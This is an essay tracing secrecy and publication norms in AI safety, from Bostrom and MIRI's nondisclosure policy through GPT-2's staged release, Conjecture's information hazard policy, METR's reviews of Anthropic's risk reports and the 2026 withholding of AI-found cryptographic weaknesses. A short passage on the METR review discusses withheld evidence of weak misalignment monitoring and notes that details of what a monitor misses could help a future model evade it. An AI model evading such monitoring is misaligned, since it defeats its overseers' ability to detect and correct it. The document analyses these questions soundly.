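Bostrom's typology lists harms but offers no way to weigh them against the benefits of publishing. He tried to weigh the two for AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, but he was most concerned about a later race in which developers would accept more risk to finish first.

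Bostrom distinguished between kinds of openness. Openness about safety measures and goals looked beneficial on nearly any view, while openness about source code and science could tighten the race between developers. For example, a laboratory twelve months ahead of its nearest rival can use a safety method that delays it by six months and still finish first. If it publishes its source code and the lead shrinks to three months, it has to choose between safety and winning. Bostrom also noted that people alive today have more to gain from fast progress than future generations do, so whether openness is desirable depends partly on whose welfare counts.

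The field was divided at the time. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create advanced AI in a few hands, which secrecy would tend to do. Bostrom's division also works only if a laboratory can tell its safety research from research that makes systems more capable, and MIRI did not think a laboratory could.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

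Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's director, explained the new policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares did not say who would decide. MIRI would withhold results even from other alignment researchers, although it might later share a finding with selected groups. The policy had no end date, and Soares warned of "potentially very long delays".

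Soares gave several reasons. MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic concepts such as optimisation, and nobody can easily predict what a clearer concept will lead to. He compared two cases from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by calculating an upper and a lower bound for every result. It makes computers more reliable but no faster, so an alignment result like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of result it would get.

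Soares also reported that fear of publishing something harmful had been stopping his colleagues from having ideas at all. Researchers said they thought more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. The policy let them have an idea first and worry about its consequences later. This is the most original part of his case, but it rests on the researchers' own reports, and a retreat also removes many distractions unrelated to publication.

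Finally, he doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's notes to those of Michael Faraday, whose intuitive understanding of electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations. Other scientists, in his view, could wait for the equations. This is a reasonable argument for not spending months writing papers but a poor one for secrecy, because MIRI could have posted rough notes with little effort and let people ignore them.

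Soares said openly that he expected the rule to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback, help others and raise money, and he thought MIRI would face most of these difficulties in full. He also acknowledged that someone else might waste effort rediscovering a withheld result in the meantime. The rule had exceptions, such as Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019 and kept his own research public by default.

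Funding was less of a problem than Soares had feared. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years, its biggest grant to the institute up to then. Soares had also predicted a "significant net speed-up" in the research, but in December 2020 MIRI reported that the new programme had largely failed and that its leaders were looking for another strategy. Secrecy may not have contributed to the failure, since most ambitious basic research fails, but it meant that few people outside MIRI could have pointed out mistakes along the way.

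### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, tried a more limited kind of withholding. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it, often for several convincing paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI published a paper describing the model but released only a version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code, saying that people might use them to produce fake news, spam or abuse on a large scale.

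OpenAI alone decided when to release larger versions. It published a model with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, it gave several universities access to study the risks. Unlike MIRI's policy, which stayed in place, the restriction ended after nine months.

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI and its partner institutions reported the results:

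- Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million version 6.72, so by August OpenAI had already released most of the persuasive power it was worried about.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for several ideologies.
- OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time, which it considered too unreliable to use alone. If one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector also misjudges 5 per cent of human posts, it will flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones in every 10,000. Five out of six accusations would be false.
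- OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the released versions.

The last finding is hard to interpret. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps few people wanted to use GPT-2 for propaganda. Many machine-learning researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get publicity, and the 2019 fears about GPT-2 look excessive now that far more capable models exist. OpenAI could reply that it was practising for those models.

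By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the withheld model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release his own copy, then changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and MIRI. He decided that GPT-2 itself was probably harmless, but he did not want to weaken a norm the field might one day need. On 22 August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy that had cost about $50,000 in computing time. OpenAI had published nearly everything competent readers needed to reproduce the model, so for about six months the restriction mainly kept it from people without money or expertise.

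### Conjecture writes down the rules

In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London. Alignment researchers had been discussing dangerous information, which they called *information hazards*, for years. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy pleaded for a policy on it in a 2020 LessWrong post, but few organisations had written one. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) is the most detailed that any AI safety group has published, and the company posted it partly so that others could adapt it.

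Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AI as capable as people, and explicitly excludes facts that would just embarrass the company. Conjecture gave five examples, three of which are new code, techniques or theories for training networks faster. The other two are attention hazards, where outsiders learn that Conjecture was using, or was even interested in, a particular technique that was already public.

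Each project is secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to a looser group, such as trusted alignment researchers elsewhere. Staff should share secrets in speech rather than in writing, and ideally should not know how many secret projects exist. If asked, they should admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a founder, loses their job.

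Leahy, as coordinator, knew every secret. Any employee could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Making a secret project less secret was much harder, because everyone on it, and Leahy, had to agree before it could become private. To make it public, everyone on it had to agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture reviewed the policy every quarter, but secrets had no expiry date.

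There is a good argument for requiring everyone's consent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg made it in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose ten people know a dangerous result, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If any of them may publish, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates this risk but makes it more likely that a harmless result is withheld. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking such a result dangerous, the chance that somebody blocks it is also 65 per cent. Conjecture's rule therefore makes sense only if publishing a dangerous result is much worse than withholding a useful one. The company evidently thought so, since secrecy, unlike publication, can be reversed. But people outside the company can't argue for releasing a result they haven't seen.

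### The companies go quiet

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. When it introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it described the model in detail but let people use it only through OpenAI's own servers. In March 2023 OpenAI left the model's size, training data and methods out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was, for now, the more important reason. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

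Other companies followed similar policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It decides case by case and has a formal review for difficult cases. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back important papers on generative AI for six months. When other companies withhold research, their managers usually decide without naming a release date. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though the 2025 criteria were also stricter.

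A company has a commercial reason to hide its methods from rivals, and hiding them also serves Bostrom's purpose of slowing a race. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributes. The distinction matters when publishing the information would help the public and hurt only the company. By late 2026 some companies were also withholding cryptographic weaknesses that their models had found, and they had a much clearer safety reason for doing so.

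### The charge of insularity

Critics in and around the field complain that these norms let a small group judge their own work. MIRI's donors had this problem from 2018 to 2020. Larks, a pseudonymous analyst who compared AI safety charities every year, wrote that MIRI's secrecy policy left him with little to judge it by. Donors had to rely on its past papers and their opinion of its staff. People who hear that results are too dangerous to publish may also assume they are important, but MIRI's were disappointing.

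The best-known personal account is by Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher until 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that MIRI had become very secretive before it announced the policy. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague might then have to reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to ask an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also recalled that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, saying that open discussion might bring it sooner.

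Taylor's account is one person's recollection, four years later, of a place where she had been unhappy. The most discussed reply, by the writer Scott Alexander, was about other influences on Taylor and her friends and did not seriously dispute her description of the research rules. Kosoy, who received funding from MIRI, replied that she did not know its secrets either. She was unconvinced by Taylor's comparison of MIRI with Leverage Research, a more controlling organisation, and thought that the subject itself puts researchers under great stress. The rules Taylor described also closely resemble those that Conjecture later published, under which colleagues could disclose only that they were doing secret work.

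Her story about the blog post is more worrying, because a forecast contains no instructions for building anything, and people need forecasts to decide how urgent the danger is. Biosecurity researchers in the same community describe a similar difficulty. According to *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, even estimating how likely a pandemic is to cause human extinction can count as hazardous, which makes it hard to compare that risk with others. People then defer to senior colleagues, who may be wrong and whose reasons nobody can check.

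Much of the harm from secrecy falls on junior researchers. A well-known scientist can still find work after several years without publishing, but a new graduate has nothing to show the next employer and has had less criticism to learn from. MIRI and Conjecture offered nothing like the dated manuscripts that protected the fission physicists' credit in 1940.

Defenders can reasonably reply that MIRI itself announced that its secret programme had failed. An institute using secrecy to protect its reputation would have had good reason not to do so. MIRI also kept publishing work it considered safe, including Scott Garrabrant's mathematics of cause and effect in 2021.

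MIRI has since put more emphasis on public argument. Yudkowsky and Soares published long arguments about AI risk from late 2021 onwards, and in January 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. It has not said that keeping research secret was a mistake. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Thousands of strangers have reviewed the book's central argument, which makes it hard to describe MIRI as a group that avoids outside criticism. But that argument doesn't depend on the withheld research, most of which outsiders still cannot assess.

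### What a reviewer saw in Anthropic's private report

Outsiders usually cannot tell what readers lose when a document is kept secret, but a review in October 2026 gave a rare chance to find out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, argued among other things that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' wishes. Anthropic also let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, read the internal version.

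Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring of the models look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

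A careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had a sound reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help an attacker, or a future model, evade it, but the omission still misled readers. Bostrom had hoped that developers could be open about safety while keeping their methods secret, but here Anthropic thought it should withhold some of the evidence about safety.

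Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it removed nothing and that they made only minor changes after hearing its comments. They did a light review based entirely on the internal report, so they could not check whether that report had left anything out. METR has worked under similar conditions before. For a March review, METR (2026) received a version of an earlier Anthropic report with five passages that the public could not read. METR also needed approval from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to include their private evidence in its first report on risks inside AI companies.

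On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reported that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still remove confidential facts, and soon did so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

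Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That description fits both the development hazard and trade secrets.

In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated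 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but omitted how close that guess was to 2.

Some critics doubt that METR's assessments can make up for the lack of public scrutiny. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic could revoke any power it has, and that it is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit. METR's published criticisms show that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but readers have to trust that it was equally blunt about the evidence they can't see.

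Anthropic disclosed much that it could have kept quiet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses several of the admissions, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), however, he regretted the November redactions. For that assessment, METR at least published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they are relying on METR's word. In August, readers of Anthropic's report could not have known that the missing examples counted against the company's monitoring.

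## AI companies withhold cryptographic weaknesses, July to December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on encryption methods, with enough detail for anyone to check them. One of its AI models had found both attacks. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography people rely on every day, but would not say which methods were weak or how the attacks worked.

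### The July attacks on HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the first two attacks, both found by the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. NIST was considering HAWK as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's structure would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one until Mythos did. The project took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography kept the work organised and left the mathematics to the model. Several copies of Mythos worked together, and one dismissed the successful idea as infeasible before another made it work.

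The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to break. But HAWK's main appeal was its efficiency, and it would now need keys twice as long for the same security.

The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but nobody could carry it out because it needs about 4 × 10³¹ messages chosen by the attacker. It was also much harder to check than the HAWK attack, which Anthropic could run to see whether it recovered a key. The model took a week to find the AES method, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right.

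Anthropic followed the usual rules of coordinated disclosure. It told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government and some companies advance copies, and published on 28 July. It released working code for the HAWK attack and the model's written reasoning about AES. This was an easy case, because nobody was using HAWK yet and the AES attack was impractical. Anthropic expected harder cases. It asked how researchers should react if a model found an attack with immediate real-world effects, and said that academia, government and industry would have to answer together.

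### The lattice papers of 30 November

By late November there were rumours that such an attack existed. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), The Guardian reported on 28 November that AI companies were withholding findings that might undermine the security of the entire internet. On 30 November Anthropic published several papers on lattice cryptography. The companies later said that these papers were unrelated to the rumoured findings, though it was easy to assume they were the same.

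A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems about such grids seem hard even for quantum computers. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on these problems being hard. Both standards are faster because they use lattices with extra structure. Anthropic's unreleased models found a quantum attack that exploits this structure.

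The attack improves on older ones only for very large lattices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2 to the power of *n* steps, where *n* measures the size of each structured piece, and the new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ *n*)². When *n* is 256, the exponents are 256 and 1,280, so the new attack is far slower. When *n* is 4,096, they are 4,096 and 2,880, so the new attack is far faster. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain security by using more pieces, so they never reach the sizes at which the new attack would be faster.

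Anthropic had shared drafts on 16 November with the government and with outside cryptographers, some of whom belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the computation needed to attack the real standards as "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few. The group expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether it would ever become practical. It advised people to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer operations.

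CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. If a company publishes only its successes, outsiders cannot tell whether an unbroken cipher survived a serious attack or nobody tried it. Such a list would also make it harder for a company to hide a weakness it had found, since readers would notice which ciphers were missing.

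*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports another lattice result, which would have been much more serious than Anthropic's if correct. Because Simon had published the algorithm, three other researchers were able to prove by 15 August that it could not work, however anyone repaired the argument for it.

### Three official statements in four days

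On 2 December the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but called on industry and government to upgrade quickly.

The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's guidance also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken these methods. For systems that could not move yet, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. An executive order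 from June gave agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys, until 2031 to do the same for signatures, and until 2035 to finish.

Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supported the call the same day. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA and called it "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

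On 3 December, NIST (2026) said in a short statement that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic", probably meaning the lattice papers, and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It said nothing specific about the private disclosures.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that keeps the same method will not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Both planned to move their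 own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and to finish the critical ones earlier.

The main difference from ordinary coordinated disclosure is that the companies set no date for publishing the details. The police-radio researchers waited 20 months, but the manufacturers knew that the researchers would publish.

### Reports of a pause

None of these statements mentions a pause in research. The evidence for a pause comes from journalists who rely mostly on unnamed sources. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) gives the order of their reports. The Information first wrote that OpenAI had kept its AI away from encryption-breaking mathematics. A few days later, The New York Times attributed pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic to a request from the agency. Axios and Reuters published more detail on 6 December.

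The Reuters report, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two people familiar with the matter. The Axios report, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, which interstice (2026) reposted on LessWrong, gives no source for most of its information.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Official: the companies and three US agencies |
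| The weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public | Official: the same |
| The companies and the government had discussed the problem privately since the summer | Axios, no source given |
| Anthropic has been in a holding pattern since October | Reuters, one unnamed source |
| Google effectively stopped its cryptography research in November | Reuters, two unnamed sources |
| OpenAI has paused, with no date given | Reuters, two unnamed sources, and earlier press reports |
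| The NSA may require security clearances and a first look at important findings | Reuters, two unnamed sources |

The reports do not fully agree. Reuters reported that all three companies paused at the NSA's request, while Axios found it unclear whether all of them did. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates OpenAI's pause to November and the NSA's order to the following week, after the pauses it supposedly caused. Anthropic published its lattice papers during its reported pause, though it could have finished the research earlier.

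There is also some doubt about how serious the findings are. According to Axios, the companies have not cracked encryption but told the government they plausibly could with enough computing power. That fits the official statements. Even if a mathematical shortcut lets an attack use millions of times less computation, the attack can still be too expensive for anyone but a government or a very large company.

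Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the NSA's role. On a podcast released on 6 December, he called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. OpenAI otherwise referred Reuters to the joint statement. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond.

### Guessing which algorithm

The name of the algorithm may have been the first part of the secret to leak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses that experts had made by 4 December. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the methods the NSA's guidance told operators to remove that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. These curves protect much internet traffic. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had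 told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

Nobody has confirmed any of this, and Valsorda may have read too much into a list of methods that the NSA does not currently approve for such networks anyway. But his reasoning shows why this kind of secret is hard to keep. The government wants people to replace weak cryptography but can't give them useful instructions without hinting at what is weak. The Justice Department had the same difficulty in 1979 when it tried to stop Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb.

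A company can prove that it has an attack without explaining how the attack works. If the method is fast enough to run, outside cryptographers can publish a test key, and the company can show that it has recovered the private half. If the method is too slow, the company might be able to use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser helped to invent this technique in the 1980s. Either proof would let outsiders check the company's claim, and the second might also let them check how much computation the attack needs. But a proof that outsiders can understand would have to reveal which algorithm it concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI offered neither kind of proof, so the public has to take their word, and the government's, for how bad the weaknesses are.

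### How long can the secret last?

Two companies working separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third could probably do the same. The joint statement omits whether they found the same weaknesses, which affects how strong this evidence is. If they did, two separate searches reached the same result, one that academic cryptographers had never published. Otherwise, there are several weaknesses, and a newcomer needs to find only one.

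The two searches were not completely independent, because both companies train models on the same mathematical literature and use similar methods, so they would tend to notice the same things. That both succeeded is therefore weaker evidence that a human mathematician working alone would make the same discovery, but still good evidence that another AI company working in much the same way would. The time between the two discoveries would be the most useful number for estimating how soon someone else will succeed. The companies have withheld the dates outsiders would need to calculate it, perhaps because rivals could also use it to estimate how capable a model has to be.

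One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a Chinese laboratory would match the companies' December abilities by early March 2027, and would match the abilities they used to make the discoveries even sooner. The companies' migration could continue until June. The government's deadlines for its most important systems are more than three years away, and many hospitals, banks and factories will probably take longer.

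Cost is unlikely to stop a determined government. $100 million would pay for 1,000 attempts at the price of the HAWK attack. The withheld attacks may have cost far more to find, and a foreign government would need a model about as good as Mythos or better. But unlike the first discoverers, it would know from the public December statements that the weaknesses exist, that they are mathematical, that the post-quantum standards do not share them and that a current AI model can find them. Charles Hansen reconstructed the hydrogen bomb design in 1979 with less information than that.

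The method could also be stolen. According to Axios, some intelligence officials fear that China will steal the companies' work, and the companies are responsible for their own security. The companies said on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

A reasonable guess is therefore that the secret will last months rather than years. Even a few months would help, because every system that moves to the new standards in that time will protect its later traffic from attack. The delay will not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. The NSA said that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later, so some old secrets will be exposed whenever the method gets out.

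### What the delay costs the public

The companies and agencies have a strong case for withholding the method. A replacement already exists, they have told people to adopt it, and publishing an attack now would help criminals before most users could switch. Withholding the name of the algorithm for long is harder to defend, and Soghoian's criticism is most persuasive on this point.

Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues that the public has to work from scraps of information that may be wrong. As he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and, if they speak, risk losing access to the most important event in their field during their careers. Academic cryptographers, who would normally explain such a discovery, have mostly stayed quiet. He fears that frightened organisations will rush to replace their cryptography without the years of planning and testing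 that preceded the year 2000, and will break important systems. There was some panic, and Wheatley reports that Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than 20 per cent of its value.

Organisations cannot replace all their quantum-vulnerable cryptography at once, so they need to know which part is weakest, even if officials could answer that all of it has to be replaced anyway. If the problem is limited to 256-bit curves, a hospital could replace those first and leave its 3,072-bit RSA keys for later. Silence mainly hurts the hospital if the experts have guessed correctly, because an attacker then already knows where to look. If the guess is wrong, people are hurrying to replace the wrong systems.

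Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. The agency is said to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, and it knew about differential cryptanalysis long before outsiders did. If it found the weaknesses earlier and kept them secret to read foreign messages, industry lost the chance to migrate calmly years ago. There is no public evidence that it did. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics itself. He told Reuters that with the NSA, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots", and he wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in decisions about disclosure.

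### Should the research stop as well?

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, treats disclosure and research as separate questions, though the reported pause combines them. She thinks researchers should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens working systems, especially when people need time to respond, and she welcomes closer coordination with national security agencies. But she opposes slowing the research, because cryptographers learn which systems to trust by attacking them, and nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses, so she has a financial interest in the field's growth.

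Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement and agreed that slower research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the press reports are right, both companies had already paused their own research. Reuters' sources said that AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated, and that Anthropic had lost nearly two months when defenders most needed to know which other systems were weak.

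The best argument for pausing the search for new attacks is that each one found could be stolen, and finding more does not help the companies repair the systems they already know to be weak. That could justify stopping for a few weeks while the companies improve their own security. It is a poor reason to stop for longer, because the new standards also need testing before billions of people depend on them, and Anthropic's lattice papers showed that AI can find things in this area that experts had missed.

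The NSA's reported proposals would last longer than a pause. They would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit how far commercial users could use AI to search for weaknesses, and let the agency see significant findings first. The 1981 review scheme was voluntary, but Reuters could not determine whether the new rules would be compulsory, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

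A clearance rule would be especially hard on foreign researchers, whom American AI companies employ in large numbers. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who would then lose the right to read it. Soghoian said that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and he expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans could not.

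## Which lessons transfer to AI safety, and which do not

In 2015, eleven years before AI companies withheld attacks on working cryptography, MIRI asked whether the atomic scientists' secrecy was a useful precedent. It published Katja Grace's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, which examines whether Szilard really foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI had an interest in the answer because it was trying to do the same for AI.

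### Did Szilard's secrecy do any good?

According to MIRI's *New report*, Grace found that Szilard's patent neither kept the chain reaction secret nor interested the military in it. But she found that his later campaign kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. She added that this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. MIRI noted that nobody had independently vetted these conclusions.

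Judging the campaign by its expected effect is fair, since Szilard could not have known that Germany would fail anyway. But that effect depends on how likely the withheld results were to help Germany, and the evidence that the most important one, Fermi's figure for carbon, would have helped has weakened since 2015. Park and colleagues' study of the German reports found that the Germans had practical reasons for rejecting graphite. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adds that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. They might have paid more attention to Fermi, who was far better known.

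AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) compares Szilard's efforts with work on AI risk on six features: a new kind of danger, little concern among eminent scientists, a complicated prediction, a remedy useful for little else, few chances to learn from mistakes, and a start at least fifteen years ahead. AI Impacts thought Szilard's secrecy fitted reasonably well, although the bomb came only six years after his 1939 campaign.

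AI safety resembled early fission research more closely in 2016 than it does now. Many leading AI scientists now voice their worries in public, and companies release models often enough to learn from some of their failures. An AI researcher today is more like Szilard in 1940, when colleagues were ready to listen, than Szilard in 1934, when few people believed his theory.

### Who controls the result afterwards?

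Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from the same history that prestige, expertise and good arguments are not enough to affect decisions reliably, and that anyone who wants to do so must be the person making them.

*Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Lerangis, Palladium, 2021) contrasts Szilard with Vannevar Bush. In 1945 Szilard tried to see Truman, who sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Szilard argued against bombing Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the cabinet. Byrnes recalled that "his desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me". Bush had spent years learning how Washington worked. In 1940 he won over Roosevelt's closest adviser, then got the president's approval for a new research agency in less than ten minutes.

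But Bush succeeded partly because he ran the research and left the use of the weapon to politicians and generals, which Szilard did not want to do. Ord reports that Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the scientists had thought about the subject far more than the politicians had.

Burja and Lerangis also generalise from a few failures in wartime, when almost any adviser would have struggled. Scientists have sometimes done better. In 1975 biologists who had paused certain genetic engineering experiments met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on safety rules that shaped the American government's own. Szilard had his greatest success with secrecy in 1940, when he held no office and only had to persuade other physicists. Scientists have much more control over whether they publish than over what a government does with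 their results.

AI companies may lose control over secrecy, as the nuclear physicists did. Wellerstein told Grace that control passed in stages from individual physicists to the journals, then to civilian officials and finally to the Army, between 1939 and 1943. The people who built the early arrangements expected them to be temporary, and even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war. AI companies have more power than Szilard had, because they own the models and the computers. Even so, they consulted the government in December 2026 about what to disclose, and reportedly paused research at the NSA's request.

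### How quickly do secrets leak?

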